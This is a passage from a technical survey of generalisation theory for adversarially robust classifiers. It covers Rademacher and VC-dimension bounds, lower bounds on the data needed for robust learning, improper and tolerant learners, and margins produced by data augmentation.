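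$$A\,(F\rho+Q\varepsilon)\,\frac{\sqrt{2h\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The drawback is that the training term now measures the loss of the transformed network. Consider a network with one input and two identical hidden units whose outputs cancel, $f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$. Its output is always 0, so no attack can change it. For label $+1$, the tree transform shifts the first unit's input down by $\varepsilon$ and the second's up by $\varepsilon$, so the output becomes $-2\varepsilon$ when $x\ge\varepsilon$. This gap between the transformed output and the true worst-case output can multiply from layer to layer.

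Yin and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and use a different substitute, a semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. It replaces the search for the worst perturbation with a tractable optimisation over matrices, and never underestimates the worst-case loss. The relaxation subtracts an amount from the margin that depends on the weights but not on the example, much as $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ does in the linear case. The attack therefore adds only $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ to the bound, where $b_1$ limits the sum of all absolute first-layer weights and $b_2$ the summed lengths of the output units' weight vectors. Elsewhere in the bound, the dimension appears only in a logarithm. In an experiment on the full MNIST training set, an $\ell_1$ penalty reduced the robust generalisation gap of a four-layer network, which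 is deeper than those the theorem covers.

Both substitutes give valid upper bounds on the per-example worst-case risk. But *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* points out that they do not bound the robust generalisation gap, because the substitute training loss may be far above the true worst-case training risk. A network that is robust on every training image can therefore still get a poor guarantee.

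Awasthi and colleagues avoid substitutes, but only for two classes and one hidden layer. Suppose the network has $m$ hidden units with weight vectors of $\ell_p$ norm at most $B$, output weights whose absolute values sum to at most $\Lambda$, and an activation function that is 1-Lipschitz and maps 0 to 0. If every input has $\ell_r$ norm at most $\rho_r$, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most

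$$\frac{B\Lambda\max(1,d^{1-1/p-1/r})(\rho_r+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(m+1)\log36}\Big).$$

With 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, the last factor is about 534, and no choice of norm removes it. Offsetting it would require about 285,000 times as many examples.

For ReLU networks, Awasthi and colleagues also propose replacing this factor with data-dependent quantities. At the worst perturbation of an image, each hidden unit is active, inactive or exactly at its threshold, and the new bound depends on how many different patterns of these states the training images produce. Under further assumptions, the number of patterns is at most $m$ raised to a power of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. This limit grows as the perturbations shrink, so it is of little use when they are small.

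### Covering the transformations as well as the models

*On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) handles deep networks, multiple classes and rotations with one argument. The paper describes each transformation by parameters $t$, such as an angle, and assumes that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in $t$. The proof uses a grid of parameter values fine enough that every $t$ is within $u/(2L)$ of a grid point. It makes one transformed copy of each training image for every grid point, then takes a list of functions that covers the ordinary losses on all these copies at scale $u/2$.

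For any model, the maximum loss over all transformations exceeds the maximum over the grid by at most $u/2$. Replacing a loss with its neighbour on the list changes the grid maximum by at most another $u/2$, as in the sup-norm argument in the section on shifted distributions. The maxima of the listed functions therefore cover the worst-case loss class at scale $u$. Unlike in the sup-norm argument, two losses have to be close only at finitely many points around the training images.

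The copies exist only in the proof, and the sample size in the bound is still the $n$ original images. For many model classes, including norm-limited networks, the bound depends on the number of copies only through the square root of its logarithm. With 100 grid values per parameter, an additive attack on 784 pixels has $100^{784}$ grid points, and the square root of the logarithm is about 60. Rotations and shears, which a $2\times2$ matrix describes, have $100^4$ grid points, and the square root of the logarithm is about 4.3. The size of the transformation family therefore matters more than the number of pixels.

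For rotations and shears, Mustafa and colleagues obtain bounds for linear classifiers and deep networks that depend on the number of pixels only through logarithms. They explain that spatial transformations leave an image's norm (the length of its vector of pixel values) unchanged. This is roughly true of rotations, but the matrices they allow can also enlarge an image, and enlarging a small bright spot until it fills the frame greatly increases the norm. For families that include such enlargements, the bound must use the largest norm of any transformed image.

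The bound for additive attacks contains two factors of $\sqrt d$. One comes from the grid, and the other from the fact that an $\ell_\infty$ attack can change the Euclidean length of an image by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Mustafa and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the earlier linear bounds are better when there are few classes.

| Result for networks | Hidden layers | Classes | Transformations | Loss in the training term |
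|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh | Any number | Any number $K$, with a factor $K$ | Additive, $\ell_p$ | Tree transform |
| Yin and colleagues | One, ReLU | Any number | Additive, $\ell_\infty$ | Semidefinite relaxation |
| Awasthi and colleagues | One | Two | Additive, $\ell_r$ | True worst case |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Any number | Any number $K$, with a factor $\log K$ | Any family in which the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters | True worst case |

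Mustafa and colleagues also prove a faster rate for smooth losses, such as a ramp with rounded corners. Such a loss is almost flat near its minimum, so models with a low training risk have similar losses and form a less complex class. If the worst-case training risk is 0, the robust generalisation gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. But a risk of 0 requires the model to classify every transformed version of every training image correctly with a sufficient margin. The complexity of the networks still multiplies the rate, so the bound can remain vacuous at realistic sample sizes.

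### A distribution on which robustness takes more data

An upper bound cannot show that robust learning needs more data, since a better proof might lower the bound. The lower bounds for linear classifiers and networks cannot show this either, because they concern the worst model in a class and training may find a better one. The question became pressing in 2018, when adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images, as Yin and colleagues recount.

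Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) settled the question for one distribution in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Here $\theta$ is the unknown mean of the positive class, not a model's parameters. The length of $\theta$ is about $\sqrt d$, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single example is then enough to learn a linear classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%.

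Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$, by contrast, no learner can do much better than guessing with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. This holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier, regardless of computing power. For $\varepsilon$ between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples suffice, and the learner only has to multiply each example by its label and average the results. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robustness therefore takes about $\sqrt d$ times as much data, up to a logarithmic factor.

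The proof draws $\theta$ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is some vector $z$. Because the data are noisy, the entries of $z$ are small. If none exceeds $\varepsilon$, the adversary can subtract $z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner knows, both classes then follow the same distribution around 0, and any classifier is wrong half the time. The expected robust error is therefore at least

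$$\frac12\,\Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\right],$$

where $v$ is a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions.

Suppose $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma^2=420$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. One example gives an ordinary error of about 1%. With four examples, every learner has an expected robust error of at least 38%, by the formula. Averaging about 105 examples lowers the robust error to about 1%. The number of examples needed to reach that robust error is therefore between 4 and about 105, well below the factor of 1,000 that $\sqrt d$ alone might suggest.

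The adversary in this proof applies the same shift to every input in a class. The lower bound therefore also applies, even without an attacker, when the class means move between training and use. It does not automatically extend to rotations or other small families of transformations, which may not contain the required shift.

The result also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate of the input is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches a pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear learners again need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for attacks near the largest size that a linear classifier can withstand. A non-linear learner needs only one example for any $\varepsilon<1$, because it first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, which undoes the attack.

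Schmidt and colleagues found the same contrast in images. Adding a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

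Standard margin bounds would not have revealed the gap between ordinary and robust learning in the Gaussian model. One example is enough for ordinary learning there, but the bounds depend on the squared ratio of input length to margin, which is of order $\sqrt d$ even without an adversary.

More recently, *Does Order Matter* (2026) derived a lower bound on the complexity of the worst-case loss class from ordinary overfitting. Suppose the labels are numbers with noise of variance $s^2$, so that no model's mean squared error on new data can be below $s^2$. If a model has a training error of only $s^2-\eta$ and its output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises the root of the training error by at most $L\varepsilon$. The robust generalisation gap is then at least

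$$s^2-\big(\sqrt{s^2-\eta}+L\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

which is positive if $L\varepsilon<s-\sqrt{s^2-\eta}$. For $s^2=0.25$, a training error of 0.09 and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09. The Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses must be at least half of that, apart from a term for sampling error. Without an attack the same formula gives 0.16, so the argument shows how much of an ordinary gap must survive under attack, not how much the adversary adds.

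## Combinatorial proofs and counterexamples

The complexity terms in the previous section depend on the size of a model's weights, whereas VC theory is based on counting label patterns. Without an adversary, some learner succeeds on every data distribution exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, and minimising the training error is then enough. Neither part of this result holds with an adversary. For some classes of VC dimension 1, every method that picks a member of the class fails on some distribution, and some classes of infinite VC dimension become easy to learn.

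Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of binary classifiers with VC dimension $v$, and let $\tilde v$ be the VC dimension of its worst-case loss class under zero-one loss. If $\tilde v$ is finite, a sample of size proportional to $\tilde v$ ensures that a low worst-case training risk carries over to new data. The main question is therefore how large $\tilde v$ can be when $v$ is small.

### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats robust training

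Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class with $v\le1$ and arbitrarily large $\tilde v$. The construction uses $m$ images with the correct label $+1$, so far apart that no two share an altered version. For each subset of these images, the class contains one classifier, which outputs $-1$ at a single altered version of each image in the subset and $+1$ everywhere else. Different classifiers use different altered versions, so at most one classifier outputs $-1$ on any given input.

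The VC dimension is at most 1. Shattering two inputs requires a classifier that outputs $-1$ on both. That classifier is then the only one that outputs $-1$ on either input, so no classifier gives the two inputs different labels.

The worst-case losses are much richer. For every subset of the $m$ images, there is a classifier that an adversary can attack on exactly those images, so the worst-case losses produce every pattern of 0s and 1s and $\tilde v\ge m$. The classifiers in the artificial one-rotation example, from the section on the consistency penalty, were already complex on rotated images. This class is simple on all inputs, altered or not, and becomes complex only when the maximum combines many altered versions of an image into one loss.

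To make learning fail, we take $3m$ images and keep only the classifiers that an adversary can attack on exactly $m$ of them. We then pick one of these classifiers at random and draw the data uniformly from the $2m$ images on which it is safe, so the class contains a perfect classifier. A proper learner sees $m$ training examples and must return a member of the class, which has $m$ vulnerable images. It can choose one whose vulnerable images are all outside the training set. But at least $2m$ images remain unseen, at least half of them belong to the population, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, at least $m/2$ of the vulnerable images therefore fall in the population, so the per-example worst-case risk averages at least $(m/2)/(2m)=1/4$. Since the risk cannot exceed 1, for some choice of the population it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

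With $m=100$, the training set contains about 79 different images out of a population of 200. Minimising the worst-case training risk brings it to 0, but the worst-case risk on new data averages about 27%. Measuring ordinary error does not reveal this gap, because every classifier in the class labels every unaltered image correctly.

For a fixed $m$ the class is finite, so a large enough sample suffices. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro rule out every sample size by combining the constructions for $m=1,2,3,\dots$ into one class. Each value of $m$ has its own images, and classifiers built for one value err on the images of all the others, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier built for a different value. The VC dimension is still at most 1, but for every $n$ there is a distribution on which $n$ examples are too few for any proper learner. A guarantee for adversarial training therefore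 cannot depend on the VC dimension of the model class alone. Adding assumption A5 of the consistency-penalty theorem does not help, since it holds here whenever the adversary treats each example separately.

### How improper learners succeed

A majority vote solves the example with $3m$ images. At most one classifier outputs $-1$ at any input, so a vote among three different classifiers outputs $+1$ everywhere and no attack succeeds. No proper learner can return this vote because it is not in the class.

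Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove that an improper learner that outputs a majority vote can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, against any adversary. Their learner adds every altered version of every training example to the data. There may be infinitely many versions, but the learner uses only finitely many candidate classifiers, so it can keep one representative of each group of versions that every candidate treats alike. It then applies boosting, which builds a sequence of classifiers and gives more weight to the versions that earlier ones got wrong. The learner finds each classifier by minimising the worst-case training risk on a subset of about $v$ original examples, and some subset always yields an error below 1/3 on the weighted versions. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on any given altered version, so the majority vote has a worst-case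 training risk of 0.

The proof that the vote also works on new data never uses $\tilde v$. It relies on sample compression: the whole vote can be reconstructed from a small number $s$ of training examples. Once those $s$ examples are fixed, the other $n-s$ act as fresh test data. If the vote has a worst-case risk above $\varepsilon$, the chance that the adversary can attack none of the other examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-s}$. There are at most $n^s$ ways to choose the $s$ examples in order, so the union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

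$$r_{\text{ex}}\le\frac{s\log n+\log(1/\delta)}{n-s}$$

for every such vote with a worst-case training risk of 0. With $n=10{,}000$, $s=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 9.3%.

The number $s$ is of order $v\,v^*$, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which the inputs produce every combination of answers. The learner then needs a sample of order

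$$\frac{v\,v^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{v\,v^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta.$$

For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is at most proportional to $v$, so the sample-size bound grows roughly as $v^2$. In general, we know only that $v^*<2^{v+1}$, which allows $v^*$ to be as large as 2,047 when $v=10$. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$ worsens to $1/\varepsilon^2$, with additional logarithmic factors.

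Each round of boosting also requires minimising a worst-case training risk exactly. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) examines whether an ordinary, non-robust learner could be used instead. For $k$ possible changes per input, its method calls the ordinary learner about $\log^2k$ times, and at least about $\log k$ calls are necessary, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) report in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*.

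Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary may replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro note that a single example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible function. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) analyses a slightly weaker adversary, who may flip all but one of the bits in a string and so can reach every string except the exact opposite. If the labels follow a fixed rule, a classifier that disagrees with the rule on just one string has a worst-case loss of 0 only at the opposite of that string. Any other classifier's worst-case loss is the same at every string. No classifier can then have loss 1 on one of three strings and 0 on the other two, so $\tilde v\le2$ for any class, however large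 its VC dimension.

### Finite families cost a logarithm

If the family contains only $k$ transformations, a small VC dimension does guarantee that worst-case training risk generalises, because $\tilde v$ is at most of order $v\log k$. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, credit this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*.

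The proof counts label patterns. Apply all $k$ transformations to $n$ examples, which gives $nk$ inputs. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most $(enk/v)^v$ different labellings of $nk$ inputs. The labelling of these inputs determines the worst-case loss on every example, so the worst-case losses produce no more patterns than that. To shatter the $n$ examples they would need $2^n$ patterns, hence

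$$2^n\le\Big(\frac{enk}{v}\Big)^v,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac nv\le\log_2\Big(ek\,\frac nv\Big).$$

Solving for $n/v$ shows that $\tilde v$ is at most about $6.5v$ for five transformations and $15.4v$ for a thousand. The same count also gives a bound directly. The largest gap between worst-case risk and worst-case training risk in the class is on average at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v(\log(nk)+1-\log v)}{n}}.$$

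This is the VC bound from the opening section with $\log(nk)$ in place of $\log n$.

The logarithmic dependence on $k$ improves on earlier results. The 2018 version of the paper by Attias and colleagues had a factor of $k\log k$, and the main rate in the 2022 version still grows slightly faster than $k$. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had reduced the dependence to roughly $\log k$ for their improper learner, but did not know whether a proper learner could match it. A proper learner can, because the counting argument applies to any rule that minimises the worst-case training risk.

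Proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the factor $\log k$, whatever the VC dimension. In the counterexample above, each image needs a separate altered version for every classifier that is vulnerable on it. With $m=100$, the logarithm of the number of versions per image is about 187. The required sample size and $\log k$ both grow in proportion to $m$.

### One transformation for the whole distribution

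The adversary has less freedom if one transformation must apply to every example. Montasser, Shao and Abbe study this case and look for a classifier $\hat h$ whose worst-transformation risk is close to the best in the class:

$$r_{\text{trans}}(\hat h)\le\text{OPT}+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{OPT}=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}r_{\text{trans}}(h).$$

Their analysis rests on the composed class $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A$, which contains the function $x\mapsto h(a(x))$ for every classifier $h$ and transformation $a$. (They call the family $\mathcal T$ and write $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$.) The error of $h$ on transformed data is the ordinary error of $h\circ a$ on the original data, so ordinary VC theory covers every pair at once. With a sample of order

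$$\frac{\text{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

all training errors lie within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true errors, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\hat h$ minimise the training error under the worst single transformation, and let $h^*$ be the best classifier in the class. Then

$$r_{\text{trans}}(\hat h)\le\hat r_{\text{trans}}(\hat h)+\frac\varepsilon2\le\hat r_{\text{trans}}(h^*)+\frac\varepsilon2\le r_{\text{trans}}(h^*)+\varepsilon.$$

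The middle inequality holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest worst-transformation training risk. The outer two use the closeness of training and true errors.

Montasser, Shao and Abbe also prove that proper learners cannot do better in general. Their example adapts the one with $3m$ images. Each transformation moves all the images to its own set of new positions, and one classifier answers $-1$ on $m$ of the moved images. The class has VC dimension 1, the composed class has VC dimension at least $m$, and every proper learner needs a sample of order $\text{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A)$. This shows only that proper learners cannot avoid the dependence for some classes. Improper learners may need fewer examples, and a vote among three classifiers again solves this case.

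For $k$ transformations, $\text{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A)$ is at most of order $v+\log k$, because each transformation contributes at most $(en/v)^v$ label patterns and all $k$ together contribute at most $k(en/v)^v$. For an adversary that chooses a transformation separately for each example, the corresponding bound is $k^v(en/v)^v$. This choice increases the added term in the logarithm of the bound from $\log k$ to $v\log k$. With $v=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the resulting bounds on the average largest gap are as follows.

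| Transformations | Worst-transformation risk | Per-example worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 5 | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.136 | 0.208 |

Both columns assume that transformations preserve labels and that the family is known in advance. The first column also requires the attacker to commit to one transformation in advance. If the input determines the label, the same framework can express a per-example attack by adding to the family every map that picks a transformation separately for each input. But this can make the composed class far larger, and it destroys properties such as linearity, on which the next result depends.

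### Linear transformations and convolutional networks

Rotating, shifting or masking an image is a linear operation on its pixel values, at least approximately. For such transformations, Montasser, Shao and Abbe prove that $\text{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A)\le v$ if every classifier in the class begins with an unrestricted linear layer. Suppose $h(x)=f(Wx)$, where $W$ may be any matrix of a given size and $f$ stands for the later layers. If the transformation multiplies $x$ by a matrix $A$, then

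$$h(Ax)=f(W(Ax))=f((WA)x).$$

Since $WA$ is a matrix of the same size as $W$, the composed classifier already belongs to the class. Even an infinite family of linear transformations therefore does not increase the required sample size. The lemma as written allows $f$ to be any function, which would make the VC dimension infinite and the bound vacuous, but the proof also works when $f$ ranges over the later layers of a fixed architecture.

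The proof does not support the paper's claim that the result covers convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so most entries of its matrix are 0 and the rest repeat a few values. Multiplying that matrix by $A$ generally destroys this pattern.

A small network, which is not in the paper, shows that the conclusion can fail as well. Let the network multiply every pixel by one weight $w$ (a filter of size 1), average the results over the image and compare the average with a threshold. Its answer depends only on mean brightness, so the class has VC dimension 2. Let the family contain, for every set of pixels, the mask that sets those pixels to 0. Take 784 images, each with a single white pixel in a different place. For every subset of these images, some mask blacks out exactly that subset. With $w = 1$, a threshold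 between 0 and the mean brightness of an image with one white pixel separates the blacked-out images from the rest. The composed class therefore shatters all 784 images, so its VC dimension is at least 784.

Other transformations leave this network's class unchanged under composition. For example, a shift that moves pixels leaving one edge back in at the other preserves the mean brightness. For a general convolutional network, one can use the finite-family bound, or treat the network as a member of a larger class with an unrestricted first layer and use the VC dimension of that larger class. The lemma can also fail when the size of the weights is limited, since $WA$ may have larger entries than $W$.

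Montasser, Shao and Abbe also cover non-linear transformations computed by a neural network. Composing the classifier with such a transformation gives a deeper network, so known bounds on the VC dimension of networks apply, with the layers and parameters of the classifier and the transformation added together.

For inputs made of $d$ bits, they prove that

$$\text{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A)\le O(\log d)\Big(v+\sum_{i=1}^d\text{vc}(\mathcal A_i)\Big),$$

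where $\mathcal A_i$ contains the functions that compute the $i$-th output bit of each transformation. If the transformations only permute the bits, each $\mathcal A_i$ consists of the $d$ functions that read off one bit, and its VC dimension is $\log_2d$ rounded down. The finite-family bound does slightly better there. The lemma is more useful for large families. If every output bit may be any linear threshold function of the input bits, the sum is $d(d+1)$, whereas the logarithm of the number of transformations is of order $d^3$. The lemma requires the input and output to have the same length, so it does not explain how a model trained on short problems could handle longer ones.

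### Training on all copies, or playing a game

A developer may have only an ordinary training procedure that minimises average error. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under any transformation, running this procedure once on all transformed copies of the training set finds a classifier for which all three training risks are 0. The theorem above then applies, and for a finite family, the bound with $\log(nk)$ also covers per-example attacks.

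When no classifier is perfect, a single training run on all transformed copies can select one with a high worst-transformation risk. Suppose there are ten transformations. One classifier makes no errors under nine of them but errs half the time under the tenth, and another errs 6% of the time under each. The run selects the first because its average error is lower, at 5%, although its worst-transformation risk is 50% rather than 6%.

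A similar failure occurs with per-example attacks. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with threshold classifiers on the number line. In a version with 200 training examples and 100 altered copies of each, one classifier errs on a single copy of each of 99 examples, while a second errs on all 100 copies of one example. Training on all copies selects the first because it makes 99 errors rather than 100, but its worst-case training risk is 49.5%, compared with 0.5% for the second.

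For the worst-transformation risk, Montasser, Shao and Abbe replace the single run with a game. An opponent starts by weighting all $k$ transformations equally. In each round, the learner trains a classifier on transformed data drawn according to the weights. The opponent then uses the multiplicative weights rule to increase each transformation's weight in line with the classifier's error under it. After $8\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, each prediction is made by one of the trained classifiers, picked at random. Multiplicative weights guarantees that the opponent does nearly as well on average as it would have with the best single transformation. In every round, the learner's classifier is also nearly as accurate as the best one for that round's weights. Together with the bound for $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal A$, these two facts limit the error under every transformation to $\text{OPT}+\varepsilon$.

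The number of rounds grows slowly with $k$ but quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, five transformations require 1,288 training runs and a thousand require 5,527. The family must also be finite, because a classifier trained on finitely many shifts of a point may fail on another.

Ahmadi and colleagues use a similar game for per-example attacks, with separate weights for the copies of each example, and return a single majority vote. Their guarantee is $2\,\text{OPT}+\varepsilon$, where OPT is now the lowest per-example worst-case risk in the class. The factor 2 arises because a majority vote can be wrong when only half of its members are. The sample size has order $v(\log k)^2/\varepsilon^4$, up to further logarithms, so using an ordinary training procedure requires extra data.

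A badly chosen family of transformations can make the objective useless. If one transformation destroys so much information that every classifier errs 49% of the time, a classifier that errs 49% under all transformations scores as well as any other. Montasser, Shao and Abbe therefore suggest maximising the number of transformations under which the training error stays below a chosen level. They also analyse an objective that subtracts from each error the lowest error attainable under that transformation.

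### Learning with tolerance

The results so far require the learner to match the best classifier against exactly the same adversary. Ashtiani and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that this is stricter than most applications need, because nobody knows precisely how large a harmless perturbation may be. They let the learner defend against perturbations of size $r$ while comparing it with the best classifier against perturbations of size $(1+\gamma)r$:

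$$r_{\text{ex}}^{(r)}(\hat h)\le\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}r_{\text{ex}}^{((1+\gamma)r)}(h)+\varepsilon.$$

With a tolerance of $\gamma=0.25$, a learner that defends against changes of 8/255 per pixel competes with the best classifier against changes of 10/255.

Tolerance gives a guarantee for a common practical method. The learner moves each training input to a random point within $(1+\gamma)r$ of it and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. For each new input, it returns the label that this classifier gives to most points within $\gamma r$. If an adversary moves an input $x$ by at most $r$, the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around the moved input lies inside the ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ around $x$. In $d$-dimensional Euclidean space, the small ball fills a fraction $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^d$ of the large one. If the classifier errs on less than $\frac{1}{3}(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^d$ of the large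 ball, it errs on less than a third of every such small ball, so the majority label is correct wherever the adversary moves $x$.

The ordinary error on randomly moved inputs therefore has to be extremely small in high dimensions. The sample size is of order

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big(1+\frac1\gamma\Big)^{d},$$

and the theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect against the larger perturbations. For 784 pixels and $\gamma=0.25$, the last factor is about $10^{548}$.

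Without tolerance, the method can fail even on the number line. Suppose the data consist of the points $-1$ and $1$ with different labels, the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1, and the class contains all thresholds. Only the threshold at 0 has zero worst-case risk, and training on randomly moved points almost never finds it. Every other threshold has a worst-case risk of at least 1/2. With tolerance, the learner is compared with the best threshold against a stronger adversary, whose enlarged neighbourhoods overlap. Every threshold has a worst-case risk of at least 1/2 against this adversary, so the learner no longer has to match zero risk.

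The 2022 paper also gives a learner based on boosting and sample compression, which needs a sample of order $v\,d\log(1+1/\gamma)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not require a perfect classifier to exist. In the example with 784 pixels, $d\log(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 1,262. The bound does not depend on the dual VC dimension because boosting only has to make the error on the larger neighbourhoods very small, and smoothing then removes the remaining errors on the smaller ones. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) replaces compression with a modified form of robust training, but only for classes that satisfy a regularity condition.

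A simpler method needs no such condition. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, minimise the worst-case training risk at radius $(1+\gamma)r$ and then smooth the resulting classifier over radius $\gamma r$. The proof combines the volume argument with the bound for finite families. It places a finite set of test points, which the algorithm never uses, inside each large ball so that any classifier in the class that is correct on all of them is wrong on only a tiny fraction of the ball. About $v(1+1/\gamma)^d$ points are enough, up to a constant. An adversary limited to these points has $k$ options, where $\log k$ is about $\log v+d\log(1+1/\gamma)$. The worst-case training risk therefore generalises to new data for this limited adversary, and smoothing extends the protection to every point within $r$. If a perfect classifier exists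 at the larger radius, the sample size grows linearly with $d$ and, up to logarithms, with $v$. A variant with a discrete cover of the input space handles the general case.

The smoothing step is necessary. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance, for ordinary balls in Euclidean space. They call their learner "almost proper" because it returns a smoothed version of a member of the class. For exact robustness, they report that the best known sample sizes are still exponential in the VC dimension and that the learners achieving them are impractical.

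Another relaxation lets the learner ignore a small fraction of the perturbations of each input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies it to a variant of the VC-dimension-1 counterexample in which each classifier errs on small regions of the neighbourhoods instead of single points. Learning against a full adversary requires a sample of order $m/\varepsilon^2$. Once the ignored fraction is at least as large as the regions, the differences between the classifiers' losses largely disappear, and a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, regardless of $m$. The learned classifier resists nearly all random perturbations, but an attacker who searches for the remaining regions can still defeat it.

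## Proofs about training on augmented or generated samples

Most of the bounds so far contain the worst-case training risk, which requires the maximum loss over all transformations of each training image. Ordinary augmentation instead minimises the average loss on a few randomly transformed copies of each image, or on new images from a generative model. A model can fit all of the copies and still fail on a transformation between the sampled ones.

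Most theorems about training on augmented or generated samples bound the ordinary risk on unaltered images, but two lines of work consider an adversary. One shows how many augmented copies are needed to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training data, and the other gives conditions under which generated images help adversarial training.

### How many copies force a margin

A classifier's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. If the classifier labels every training example correctly with a margin above $\varepsilon$, no change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ causes an error on the training set, so the worst-case training risk is 0. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, calculate how many altered points guarantee a margin for every linear classifier that separates the augmented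 data.

In $d$ dimensions, adding fewer than $d+1$ points always leaves some separating classifier with a margin of 0. With $d+1$ well-placed points, every separating classifier has the largest possible margin, $\gamma^*$, but placing them requires knowing the classifier that attains it. Practical methods alter each training example by a limited amount, and for some datasets every example then needs its own altered copy to guarantee a positive margin. Suppose the positive examples lie far apart on a steep parabola and the negative ones lie well below it. If one positive example has no altered copy, the tangent to the parabola at that example separates the classes but passes through the example, so its margin is 0.

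Random noise is an inefficient way to create a margin in high dimensions. Suppose each copy adds a random vector of length $r$ to a training example, and there are $N$ copies in total. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the least favourable classifier has a margin of at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{d}}.$$

This happens because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the copies hardly move towards the boundary. If the boundary with margin $\gamma^*$ is slid towards one class until it meets a copy or a training example, it still separates the data, and its margin is at most the largest distance any copy moved towards it. For 784 pixels, a million copies and $\delta=0.05$, this limit on the margin is $0.21r$. Raising it to $0.5r$ would take about $2\times10^{41}$ copies.

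Longer noise vectors work better. In the same example, $r$ can be as large as $4.8\gamma^*$ before copies are likely to cross the boundary with the largest margin. In general, this limit grows as $\gamma^*\sqrt{d/\log N}$, and Rajput and colleagues prove that polynomially many copies with noise of a suitable length of this order guarantee a margin that is a constant fraction of $\gamma^*$. Much longer vectors mix the classes. With one training example per class, $16d$ noisy copies of one example and $r$ above about $15\sqrt d\,\gamma^*$, almost certainly no linear classifier fits the augmented data. A developer who relies on noise therefore has to add noise much larger than the attacks the classifier should resist, but small enough that the classes don't overlap. Similar results hold for some non-linear classifiers, including nearest-neighbour ones.

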